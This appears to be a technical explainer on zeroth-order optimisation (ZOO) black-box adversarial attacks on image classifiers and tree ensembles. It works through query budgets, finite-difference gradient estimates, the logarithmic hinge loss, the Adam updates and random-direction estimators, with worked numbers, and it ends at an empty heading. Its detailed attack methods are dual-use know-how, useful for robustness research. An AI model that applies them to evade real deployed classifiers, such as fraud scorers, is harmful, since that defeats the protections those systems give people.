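# Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) attacks: query cost, model size and tree models

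## What a black-box attacker can see and what it pays for

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is a method for making a machine-learning classifier err by changing its input slightly. Zeroth-order optimisation means minimising a function using only its values, without its derivatives. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to neural networks that recognise images. It assumed an attacker who can send images to the network and read the resulting scores, but who knows nothing about how the network produces them. The attack works, but it can be very slow. One run in the paper took 260 minutes for a single image. Its speed depends on the model under attack and on how much of that model the attacker can see.

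### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a card payment, and returns a score for each class. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. In the 260-minute run, which was targeted, Chen and colleagues got a network to label a bagel "grand piano", a class whose score started at 0.0006%.

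Calling a change "slight" requires a way to measure it. If x is the original input and x + δ is the altered one, then δ, the perturbation, lists the change to every pixel. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which the model must misclassify x + δ and the norm (the overall size) of δ must not exceed a fixed limit R. Most papers use one of two norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

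Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Raising one pixel by 0.03 and lowering another by 0.04 gives a change with an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. Changing all four pixels by 0.025 gives the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm of only 0.025. The gap between the norms can be wider in larger images. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and changing each by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 5.2. A success rate therefore means little without the norm and the budget used. Neither norm determines whether two images look alike to a person, and Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity an open question.

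### The gradient, from inside and from outside

An attacker looking for a good perturbation wants to know which way to change each pixel, and the gradient gives that direction. It has one entry per input, which is the rate at which an output, such as the score of the correct class, changes as that input rises. If the entry for a pixel is −2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02. The attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recompute the gradient, and repeat.

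A white-box attacker, who has the model's structure and weights, gets the whole list of slopes from one backward pass. This is backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks and is a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes y and stores the logarithm, the product and the sine. The backward pass works from y back to the inputs, multiplying by the slope of each operation along a route and adding the results where routes meet. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm (slope 0.5) and the product (slope 5), so its entry is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product (slope 2) and the subtracted sine (slope about −0.28), so its entry is about 1.72. One backward pass gives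 both entries, and it would still give every entry if the function had a million inputs.

The backward pass is so valuable because the amount of computation it needs barely depends on the number of inputs. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem that if a program computes a function in T elementary operations, then the function and its entire gradient can be computed in at most C × T operations, where C depends only on the set of elementary operations allowed. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed ceiling of 6 for C and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a figure of 4 to 5. Baydin and colleagues also timed the alternative, finite differences, which estimate each slope from the function's values at two nearby points. On a thermodynamic formula with 50 variables, computing the gradient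 took 1.96 times as long as one plain evaluation with the backward pass and 28.63 times as long with finite differences.

The backward pass needs the stored intermediate results and the graph of operations that produced them. A black-box attacker has neither and can only submit inputs and collect outputs. Gasnikov and colleagues make the general point that when a function's values come from a physical measurement or somebody else's software, there is no graph to run the backward pass on. In their comparison, evaluating a function takes T operations and gives one number, while computing its gradient takes a small multiple of T and gives one number for each input variable. The attacker can get information only at the first rate.

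### Three kinds of access

A query is one input sent to the target model and the output it returns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they use interfaces already open to ordinary users. The attacker's method depends on what the interface returns.

If the model returns scores, the attacker can mount a score-based attack, which alters the input slightly and uses the effect on the scores either to estimate the gradient or to decide whether to keep a random change. ZOO estimates the gradient. The most query-efficient score-based attacks now need only dozens of queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026).

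If the model returns only the winning label, the attacker must use a decision-based (label-only) attack. This usually starts from a heavily altered input that the model already misclassifies and moves it back towards the original while keeping the label wrong. A label carries much less information than a set of scores, so these attacks take thousands of queries according to Dashtbani and colleagues, and often up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

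An attacker who cannot query the target can still use a transfer attack, which means computing an adversarial example on a substitute model, whose gradients are fully available, and trying it on the target. Generating the example takes zero queries to the target, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies in its threat model. However, the example is not guaranteed to fool the target, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses.

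Chen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who can query and call the last situation "no-box", while most later authors also call transfer attacks black-box. Some transfer attackers do query the target, to train their substitute on its replies. Which kind of access is realistic depends on the service. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats label-only attacks as the most practical because widespread applications typically return only a label, while Javeri and colleagues worry about deployed classifiers that have to return confidence scores.

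### Trees, forests and boosted ensembles

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on neural networks, but they note that it can in principle run against any classifier with the same kind of inputs and outputs. Decision trees are a large group of such classifiers and are especially common for tabular data.

A small decision tree might score card payments for fraud using the amount and the age of the account. The top split sends payments above $500 right and the rest left. On the right, a second split leads to a leaf with a score of 0.9 for accounts younger than 30 days and a leaf with 0.4 for older ones. On the left, a third split leads to a leaf with 0.2 for payments above $100 and a leaf with 0.05 for smaller ones. A payment of $620 from a 12-day-old account goes right, reaches the leaf for young accounts and scores 0.9. Scoring a payment involves nothing more than this walk from root to leaf. CRIL's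 *Boosted Tree Explanations* describes the same process, in which an input goes left or right at each node according to whether it satisfies the node's condition. This tree has depth 2, three splits and four leaves. *Ensembles*, in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, gives the general rule that a tree of depth h has at most 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 splits.

A single tree is rarely accurate enough, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree trains with some randomness, so the trees make different errors, which averaging partly cancels. scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities, whereas in the original design each tree voted for one class. Suppose three trees give our $620 payment scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for fraud. Averaging gives a score of 0.6, while voting gives two out of three votes for fraud.

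A boosted ensemble grows its trees in sequence and fits each new one to the error that remains after the earlier trees. Each leaf holds a real number, which can be negative, and the model adds up the values of the leaves an input reaches. If the payment lands in leaves with values 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the total is 1.0, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that into a probability of 0.73. With more than two classes, each round of training adds one tree per class, so ten classes and 100 rounds make 1,000 trees, and the softmax function converts the ten totals into probabilities. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for one popular implementation, notes that forests and boosted ensembles are the same kind of model and differ only in training, so one prediction program can serve both. In both, the score is constant within a region of inputs and jumps at the region's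 border.

### Queries, time and model size

The time an attack takes follows from a simple product:

attack time = N × t / s

N is the number of queries, t is the time the model takes to answer one query alone, and s is the speedup factor from batching or parallel hardware. A batch of 128 inputs counts as 128 queries, so batching shortens the attack without reducing N. It does not help against a service that charges or sets limits by the query. In optimisation theory, Gasnikov and colleagues similarly distinguish the number of calls to a function from the computation each call requires.

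Chen and colleagues' largest target is Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes a 299-by-299 colour photograph as 268,203 numbers. Estimating the slope for each number takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 536,406. Chen and colleagues put a single evaluation at tens of milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds per query, without batching, one gradient takes about four and a half hours, whereas a white-box attacker can get it with the computation of a few evaluations.

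ZOO avoids this by estimating only some of the slopes before each update. In the untargeted runs on Inception-v3, it made at most 1,500 updates, each from 128 estimated slopes. That is about 384,000 queries in some 20 minutes, or 3.1 milliseconds per query. The bagel took 20,000 such updates, or about 5.1 million queries, in 260 minutes, which is 3.0 milliseconds per query. So t / s was nearly the same in both cases, and the thirteenfold difference in time came from N. If a lone query took 30 milliseconds, batching cut the time per query by a factor of about ten.

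The formula does not account for whether the attack succeeds. The 20-minute runs found an adversarial example for 88.9% of the 150 images, compared with 100% for a white-box attack, and Chen and colleagues chose the bagel because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Researchers commonly cap the number of queries, and lowering the cap makes any attack look faster but causes more of its attempts to fail. A comparison is meaningful only if it reports query count, time per query and success rate separately.

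"Model size" is also ambiguous, because people use it for at least three properties. Input dimension, d, is the number of pixels or features that the attacker can change. It affects N, since an attacker who probes inputs one at a time has more of them to probe. Computation per prediction is the work needed to answer one query, and it sets t. Complexity of the output surface is how much the score bends or jumps as the input changes, and it can affect both N and the chance of success. For smooth functions, theorists capture part of this complexity with a constant L, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Gasnikov and colleagues give the classical bound for gradient descent on convex (bowl-shaped) functions, in which the number of steps grows in proportion to L and does not depend on the dimension. A classifier's scores are not convex, so the bound is only a guide here. It suggests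 that a higher dimension increases the number of queries a black-box attacker needs to estimate each gradient, rather than the number of gradients needed.

A model's input dimension can stay the same while the computation per prediction and the complexity of its surface grow. A forest of 1,000 trees of depth 6, trained on a table with 20 features, has an input dimension of 20, less than a ten-thousandth of Inception-v3's. One prediction takes up to 6,000 comparisons, and the surface may contain as many as 63,000 splits. Doubling the number of trees doubles both maximums but leaves the input dimension at 20. Adding layers to an image network also increases the computation per prediction without changing the number of input pixels.

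## How the ZOO attack estimates and uses gradients

ZOO is a black-box version of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which Chen and colleagues describe as one of the strongest white-box attacks of its time. The original attack needs access to the inside of the network because its loss uses values from a layer that outside users never see, and minimising the loss takes a backward pass. ZOO computes an equivalent loss from the model's output scores and estimates the gradient by querying the model. The estimates take many queries, so several other parts of the algorithm are designed to work with fewer estimates.

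### Distance plus a penalty

The attacker wants the smallest change to an image x₀ that makes the network return a chosen label t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that existing optimisers struggle with the problem in this form, because the condition on the label is highly non-linear. They therefore pick a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network returns t, and add it to the distance as a penalty. ZOO keeps their objective:

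minimise ‖x − x₀‖² + c × f(x, t), with every pixel of x between 0 and 1

The first term is the square of the L2 norm of the change. The second measures how far the attack still is from success, and the constant c sets how much distortion the attack will accept for a given amount of progress. If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image unchanged, and if c is too large, it accepts more distortion than it needs to reach the target label. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but less efficiently. They recommend the smallest c that works and find it by binary search, which means rerunning the attack for each value tried. Chen and colleagues allowed up to nine search steps on small images, starting from c = 0.01. On Inception-v3, where a search was impractical, they fixed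 c at 10.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. The one they found most effective uses the logits, the raw numbers Z that a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

f(x, t) = max( highest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ )

The difference is positive as long as some other class scores higher than the target. The constant κ is the margin by which the target's score must exceed all others, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero unless they wanted an example that would transfer to another model. With κ at zero, f falls to zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes, and stays at zero if the target's score rises further. This makes f a hinge loss. Once f reaches zero, only the distance term is left to reduce, so the optimiser can spend the rest of the run moving the image back towards the original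 without losing the target label.

### Why ZOO takes logarithms

A black-box attacker receives the probabilities F but not the logits Z. Using F instead of Z in the hinge loss works badly. In Carlini and Wagner's earlier comparison on 1,000 MNIST instances, the hinge loss on probabilities produced an adversarial example 44% of the time for target classes of average difficulty, compared with 100% for the hinge loss on logits.

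A confident network gives the target class a probability near zero, and small changes to the image barely affect that probability. For a loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. No fixed c works in both places, because a value large enough for the attack to make progress at the start is about a million times too large by the end.

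Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability before comparing them:

f(x, t) = max( highest log Fᵢ among the other classes − log Fₜ, −κ )

The bagel image shows how taking logarithms makes small changes in probability easier to measure. Inception-v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The gap between these probabilities is 0.969994, and doubling the piano's probability would shrink it by only 0.000006. The gap between their natural logarithms is about 12.0, and the same doubling would reduce it to 11.3.

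Chen and colleagues explain the logarithm in roughly these terms, as a way to lessen the dominance of one class while keeping the classes in order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, give a stronger reason. Softmax sets Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Taking logarithms gives log Fᵢ = Zᵢ − log S, and log S is the same for every class. Subtracting one class from another cancels it:

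log Fᵢ − log Fₜ = Zᵢ − Zₜ

ZOO's loss equals Carlini and Wagner's, and the attacker can compute it from the model's output alone if that output is precise enough. For an untargeted attack, the subtraction is reversed, so the loss is the log probability of the original class minus that of the most probable other class.

The equality fails when a probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Liu and colleagues had this problem with defensive distillation, a way of training networks that pushes the top probability to almost 1 and the others to almost 0. The loss started at infinity, so they added a small constant to every probability. This makes the loss finite, but nearly flat wherever the target's probability is far below the constant.

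### Measuring a slope with two queries

To find the slope of the objective at pixel i, ZOO submits the image twice, once with that pixel raised by the probe step h and once with it lowered by h:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, and f now stands for the whole objective, including the distance term. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001 in all their experiments. The 2018 paper *Prior Convictions* credits them with the first black-box attack to use finite differences in this basic form.

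Probing on both sides takes two queries per pixel, but it cancels the second-derivative error. Raising the pixel by h changes a smooth objective by about h·f′ + h²·f″/2 + h³·f‴/6, where f′, f″ and f‴ are the first three derivatives. Lowering it by h changes the objective by about −h·f′ + h²·f″/2 − h³·f‴/6. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the f″ term, and dividing by 2h leaves f′ plus an error of about h²·f‴/6. A one-sided difference would have an error of about h·f″/2. With h = 0.0001, the two-sided error scales with h² = 0.00000001 rather than h.

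That argument favours the smallest possible h, but *Prior Convictions* notes that smaller steps make the estimate less reliable because of limited precision and noise. The two scores become so close that rounding accounts for much of their difference.

Inputs can also be rounded. An ordinary image file stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is about 0.0039, or 39 times ZOO's probe step. If a service accepted only such files, both probes would nearly always round to the same image and receive identical scores, so the estimated slope would be zero. Chen and colleagues ran the target networks on their own hardware, where they could submit pixel values without this rounding.

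A fixed probe step worked poorly on time-series data. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, ran ZOO on ten combinations of network and dataset, including brain recordings and driving signals. With h = 0.0001, many estimates came out as zero and the success rate was low. Steps of 2 to 10 usually raised it. Their remedy starts with a large h and reduces it when an estimate is zero. They attribute the zeros to the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so may not respond to a small change. The loss may also contribute, because the version they print compares probabilities without logarithms, and that version goes flat when the network is confident. Their step sizes do not carry over to images, where a pixel's full range is 1.

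Chen and colleagues argue that the gradient estimates need not be very accurate. They cite the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that finds adversarial examples using only the sign of each slope.

The same two probes also give an estimate of the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, once the attacker knows the objective at the unaltered image:

ĥᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / h²

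The hat marks an estimate, so ĥᵢ is not the probe step. The middle value f(x) is the same for every pixel, so it needs only one query. Estimating slopes for 128 pixels takes 256 queries, and estimating their curvatures as well takes 257 in total.

### One update with numbers

Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacker wants it classified as "dog". Let c = 1, and consider a pixel still at its original value of 0.5.

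Raising the pixel to 0.5001 changes the scores to 0.79997 for "cat" and 0.10002 for "dog", so the loss is ln(0.79997 / 0.10002) = 2.079204. Lowering the pixel to 0.4999 gives scores of 0.80003 and 0.09998, and a loss of 2.079679. The distance term adds 0.00000001 in both cases, so it cancels. The slope is therefore (2.079204 − 2.079679) / 0.0002 = −2.375, so brightening the pixel helps the attack.

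ZOO then has to decide how far to move the pixel. Chen and colleagues got the best results with Adam, an optimiser common in neural-network training, which they apply to each pixel separately. For every pixel it stores a running average M of past slopes, a running average v of their squares, and a count T of how often it has updated that pixel. M and v start at zero. Each new slope changes them as follows:

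M ← 0.9 × M + 0.1 × ĝ

v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × ĝ²

On the first visit, M becomes −0.2375 and v becomes 0.005641. Both are too close to zero because they started there, so Adam divides M by 1 − 0.9ᵀ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵀ. With T = 1, the corrected values are −2.375 and 5.641. The pixel then changes by −η times the corrected M divided by the square root of the corrected v, where η is the step size and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With η = 0.01, the value used for small images, the change is −0.01 × (−2.375 / 2.375) = 0.01, and the pixel moves from 0.5 to 0.51.

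On a pixel's first visit, Adam moves it by η in whichever direction lowers the objective, regardless of the size of the estimated slope, unless the estimate is so close to zero that the tiny constant matters. This makes the attack tolerant of rough estimates. If rounding had turned the first "dog" score into 0.10001, the estimated slope would have been −1.875, an error of about a fifth, but the pixel would still have moved to 0.51.

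The alternative, Newton's method, divides the slope by the curvature and multiplies by the step size, so it takes shorter steps where the slope is changing quickly. With a curvature of 5, the pixel would move by 0.01 × 2.375 / 5 = 0.00475. ZOO skips the division when the estimated curvature is zero or negative. Newton's method is far more sensitive to rounding errors because the curvature formula divides by h², or 0.00000001. The same error in the fifth decimal place of the "dog" score would change the estimated curvature by 10,000.

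The small networks that Chen and colleagues attacked also have little curvature to measure. They consist mainly of ReLU units and other piecewise-linear parts, so a difference between two logits has no curvature except at its kinks. When the attack adjusts pixels directly, the only steady curvature comes from the squared distance and is 2 for every pixel. Chen and colleagues found that Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and gave less distortion. According to IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, the published code for the paper, Adam needs well-tuned parameters to do better, while Newton's method is more stable close to the optimum.

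### Batches and pixel limits

To avoid estimating a full gradient at every step, ZOO uses coordinate descent, which picks a pixel at random, estimates its slope and updates it straight away. (For a colour image, "pixel" here means one of the three colour values at a point.) Chen and colleagues compare this to training a neural network on a few examples at a time rather than the whole dataset.

The ZOO program updates 128 coordinates at a time to make good use of the graphics processor. It estimates all 128 slopes at the same image before changing any of the coordinates, so an update does not account for how changing one pixel affects the slope at another. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each pixel is changed about once every six updates.

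The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing each pixel as (1 + tanh w) / 2, which lies in that range for any number w, and adjusting w instead of the pixel. Finite differences can fail with this method when a pixel is close to 0 or 1. Changing w by 0.0001 moves a pixel at 0.5 by 0.00005, but moves one at 0.999 by only 0.0000002, and the change in the scores can be lost to rounding error. Chen and colleagues had this problem on MNIST when pixels were close to pure black or pure white, so they adjusted the pixels directly there and clipped any that left the range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, most pixels lie away from the limits, and the tanh version converged faster.

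### What large images require

The 1,500 updates of an untargeted run on Inception-v3 allow 192,000 slope estimates, fewer than the number of input coordinates. If ZOO chose among all the coordinates at random, each would be estimated 0.7 times on average, and many would never be updated. Chen and colleagues therefore make the perturbation coarser than the image. The attacker adjusts a grid of 32 by 32 points with three colours each, 3,072 numbers in all. Bilinear interpolation, an ordinary image-resizing method, enlarges the grid to 299 by 299 before it is added to the full-resolution photograph. The 192,000 estimates then average about 62 per number.

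The size of this grid is the attack space. A small attack space is quick to search but may not contain an adversarial example, while a large one probably does but takes much longer to search. Chen and colleagues found no example for the bagel at 32 by 32. Their hierarchical attack starts with a small grid and enlarges it when progress slows, carrying the perturbation over each time. In the bagel run, the grid went from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 at update 2,000, and to 128 by 128 at update 10,000. Each number in the grid therefore got about 83 turns at each of the first two sizes, and there was time for 26 turns for each of the 49,152 numbers in the largest grid.

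Once the grid is large, ZOO also switches from choosing coordinates uniformly to importance sampling. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than pixels in the corners, and the perturbation so far suggests where the important ones are. The program divides the grid into regions, finds the largest change made in each, and picks coordinates with probabilities proportional to those changes. It samples a region whose largest change is 0.08 four times as densely as one whose largest change is 0.02. Because this method favours places the attack has already altered, it would be risky at the start, so Chen and colleagues leave it off in the 32-by-32 space to search that space thoroughly.

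The last addition corrects a side effect of Adam's stored averages. When the target class first becomes the most probable, the hinge loss drops to zero and the optimiser should start reducing the distortion. Chen and colleagues found that it kept increasing the target's probability instead. They think the stored averages were out of date because each coordinate is updated so rarely. The pixel from the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on its second visit the slope has changed from −2.375 to +1, so that the pixel should now get darker. M is then −0.11375 and v is 0.006635, which after correction give a step of +0.0033, so the pixel gets brighter again. ZOO avoids this by resetting all the stored values to zero when the attack first succeeds.

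Chen and colleagues tested these additions on the bagel by removing one at a time from a run of 20,000 updates:

| Version of the attack | First success (update) | Final L2 distortion | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.735 |
| Without stepwise enlargement | none | – | 62.439 |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.216 |
| Without the Adam reset | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.111 |

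The attack succeeded only with stepwise enlargement. With c at 10 and a log gap of 12.0, the objective started at about 120, and without enlargement it had fallen only about halfway when the run ended. With importance sampling, the first success came 2,176 updates, or an eighth, sooner. The reset lowered the final distortion by 1.6%, which is less than the paper's "noticeably" suggests. Each setting was run once, on the same image, and ZOO picks its coordinates at random, so the two smaller effects might change with different random choices.

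The successful run ended with "grand piano" in first place at just over 0.6% probability and "bagel" at about 0.6%. The top probability can be this low because Inception-v3 divides probability among 1,000 classes. A hinge loss with no margin should produce a narrow lead, since widening the lead does not lower the loss.

### Results in 2017

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner, who had reached 99.5% and 80% accuracy with them. For the targeted tests, they took 100 images from each dataset, skipped those the network already misclassified, and tried to make the network assign each remaining image to each of the nine other classes. They used 200 images for the untargeted tests. Their baseline was Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

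| Test | White-box success, L2 | ZOO with Adam | ZOO with Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.481 | 100%, 1.496 | 100%, 1.515 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.007 | 98.9%, 1.987 | 98.9%, 2.057 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.180 | 100%, 0.200 | 100%, 0.236 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.380 | 96.8%, 0.399 | 97.0%, 0.542 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 100%, 0.373 | 88.9%, 1.199 | – |

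On the two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, lacking access to the gradient barely reduced the attack's success rate or image quality. ZOO with Adam succeeded in every untargeted test, and its average distortion was 1% higher than the white-box attack's on MNIST and 11% higher on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 both attacks ran for up to 1,000 updates, but each update changed all 3,072 coordinates in the white-box attack and 128 in ZOO. ZOO's distortion was lower only in the targeted MNIST tests, and this is probably not a real advantage. If the averages cover only successful attacks, as is usual, ZOO's average leaves out the 1.1% of cases in which it failed, which are likely to be hard ones that need larger changes. ZOO also succeeded far more often than attacks through a substitute model, especially in targeted tests.

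Inception-v3 was harder to attack. The test used photographs that were at least 299 by 299 pixels and that the network classified correctly. ZOO had a lower success rate than the baseline and about three times its distortion. The likely causes are the limit of 1,500 updates and the coarse grid, which cannot produce the fine patterns available to a white-box attacker. Chen and colleagues expected more updates to improve both success rate and distortion. The fixed c does not explain the gap, because they used c = 10 in all their Inception-v3 experiments.

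Even the larger distortion looks small. Spread over 268,203 numbers, an L2 norm of 1.199 is a typical change of 0.6 of a brightness level, and the bagel's 3.425 is 1.7 levels. With changes this small, rounding becomes a problem for an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file, where every value must be a whole level. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding slightly degrades an adversarial example, and they correct this, where necessary, with a further search over whole-number values. In a black-box attack, that search would take more queries.

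The paper's only evidence on targeted attacks against Inception-v3 is the bagel image, so it gives no success rate. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that shares several authors with the paper, tested ZOO on 50 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels. With up to 20,000 updates, ZOO succeeded on 76% of them. The grid in these tests stayed at about 3,000 numbers, the size that had been too small for the bagel, so enlarging it in steps might have raised the success rate.

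All of these targets are neural networks. ZOO can in principle run against other classifiers, but Chen and colleagues leave those to future work. The program would run, because the formulas do not refer to layers or weights, but it is less certain to make progress. The convergence results Chen and colleagues cite for zeroth-order optimisation assume a smooth function whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Even then, they guarantee only convergence to a point where the slope is zero, which need not be an adversarial example. A classifier can also return valid probabilities that are identical at both probes. The estimated slope is then zero, and if that happens on every visit to a pixel, Adam never moves it.

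## What determines the number of queries

ZOO takes two queries for every slope it estimates, so a run of T updates, each covering B coordinates, costs

N = 2 × B × T

The input dimension d does not appear in this formula, but it affects the number of queries through T, because an attack with more coordinates to adjust usually needs more updates to succeed. Later attacks replaced single coordinates with random directions. Some papers describe the resulting cost as independent of dimension, which is true of each update but generally not of the whole attack.

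### Counting ZOO's queries

Estimating a full gradient takes 2d queries. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is 24,576 queries for a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels, and add that gradient descent may need hundreds of steps. On Inception-v3, one hundred full gradients would take 53.6 million queries.

Each ZOO update changes 128 coordinates and takes 256 queries. The table gives the total number of queries for each test and compares it with the number needed for full gradients.

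| Test | Input dimension d | Queries for one full gradient | Limit on ZOO's updates | Queries at the limit | Equivalent in full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1,568 | 3,000 | 768,000 | 490 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 1,000 | 256,000 | 42 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 268,203 | 536,406 | 1,500 | 384,000 | 0.7 |
| Inception-v3, bagel | 268,203 | 536,406 | 20,000 | 5,120,000 | 9.5 |

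The limit for MNIST is twice the limit for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, although an Inception-v3 image has 342 times as many numbers. On the small datasets, the limit applies separately to each value of c, the constant that weighs success against distortion. Nine values would allow up to 6.9 million queries on MNIST, though a run stops early if the loss has not fallen for 100 updates. These figures are limits the researchers chose, so they cannot show how the number of queries needed grows with dimension.

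The number of queries also depends on when the attacker stops. The bagel run first succeeded after 3.9 million queries and used another 1.2 million to reduce the distortion, so stopping at the first success would have reduced the total by almost a quarter. Importance sampling reduced the number of queries needed to reach that first success by about 557,000.

### Measuring along random directions

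Instead of changing one pixel and measuring the effect, an attacker can change every pixel at once. The attacker draws a list u of d random numbers, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and submits the image with h·u added and then with h·u subtracted. The difference between the two results gives the slope along u. Multiplying that slope by u turns it into an estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over q directions improves the estimate:

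ĝ = (1/q) × Σ [ f(x + h·uₖ) − f(x − h·uₖ) ] / 2h × uₖ

Suppose an image has four pixels and the true gradient is (3, −1, 0, 2). Along the direction u = (1, 1, −1, 1), the slope is 3 − 1 − 0 + 2 = 4, so the estimate is (4, 4, −4, 4). The second entry has the wrong sign, and the third is −4 when it should be 0. Such errors cancel over many directions because the entries of u are independent and average zero. If the function is close to linear over the distance h, the average of the estimates is the true gradient.

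One estimate takes 2q queries, and the attacker can choose q in advance without regard to the size of the image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, use this formula and call the number of queries "independent of the image dimension", in contrast to the 2d queries needed for a full coordinate-by-coordinate gradient. But ZOO does not compute full gradients either. Its updates take 256 queries on both MNIST and Inception-v3, so by the same standard ZOO is also independent of dimension.

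What changes with dimension is the quality of the estimate. If g is the true gradient and the function is nearly linear, the expected squared error is

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖g‖² × (d + 1) / q

On Inception-v3, the squared error equals the squared length of the gradient when q is 268,204, which takes 536,408 queries. With two fewer queries, an attacker could measure every coordinate separately and obtain the gradient almost exactly.

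### How dimension comes back

A poor estimate can still be useful, because a small step along it lowers the loss on average. The cost of the noise is that the steps have to be small. Assume that the loss curves at the same rate L in every direction. A step of size η along the estimate then changes the loss by an expected

−η‖g‖² + (L/2) × η²‖g‖² × (1 + (d + 1)/q)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which the noise multiplies by 1 + (d + 1)/q. With the best choice of η, the expected gain is smaller than that of a white-box step by exactly this factor. Each black-box step takes 2q queries, so matching one white-box step takes

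2q × (1 + (d + 1)/q) = 2 × (d + q + 1) queries

Raising q makes each step better but uses more queries, and the two effects nearly cancel. On Inception-v3, the same progress takes 536,410 queries with one random direction per step and 536,508 with fifty. Updating one random coordinate at a time takes 2d queries, or 536,406. Under these assumptions, coordinates and random directions perform almost equally well, and the number of queries needed for a given amount of progress grows in proportion to d.

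Attackers often manage with less than one white-box step's worth of progress, because they can accept more distortion. Suppose that the loss falls in a straight line and that a white-box attacker needs a change of L2 norm R₀ to cross the decision boundary. A black-box attacker who measures q random directions, all at right angles to one another, captures on average a share q/d of the gradient's squared length. The best perturbation the attacker can build from them lowers the loss √(q/d) times as fast, so it has to be longer. If the limit on its L2 norm is R, the attack needs about

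q = d × (R₀/R)²

directions. With a limit of twice the minimum, a quarter of the directions will do. With ten times the minimum, 1% is enough, which on Inception-v3 means 2,682 directions and about 5,400 queries. Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a guide, but they explain how an attack can succeed with far fewer queries than a single full gradient would take.

For a fixed ratio of R to R₀, the number of directions is still proportional to d. A limit in the L-infinity norm can hide this growth, because the total L2 change it allows rises with the square root of d. A limit of 0.05 per input value allows a total L2 change of up to 1.4 on an MNIST image and 25.9 on an Inception-v3 image. If the distance to the decision boundary does not rise as well, the attacker can change the larger image by more relative to that distance, which can offset the effect of the extra dimensions.

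### What the convergence theorems guarantee

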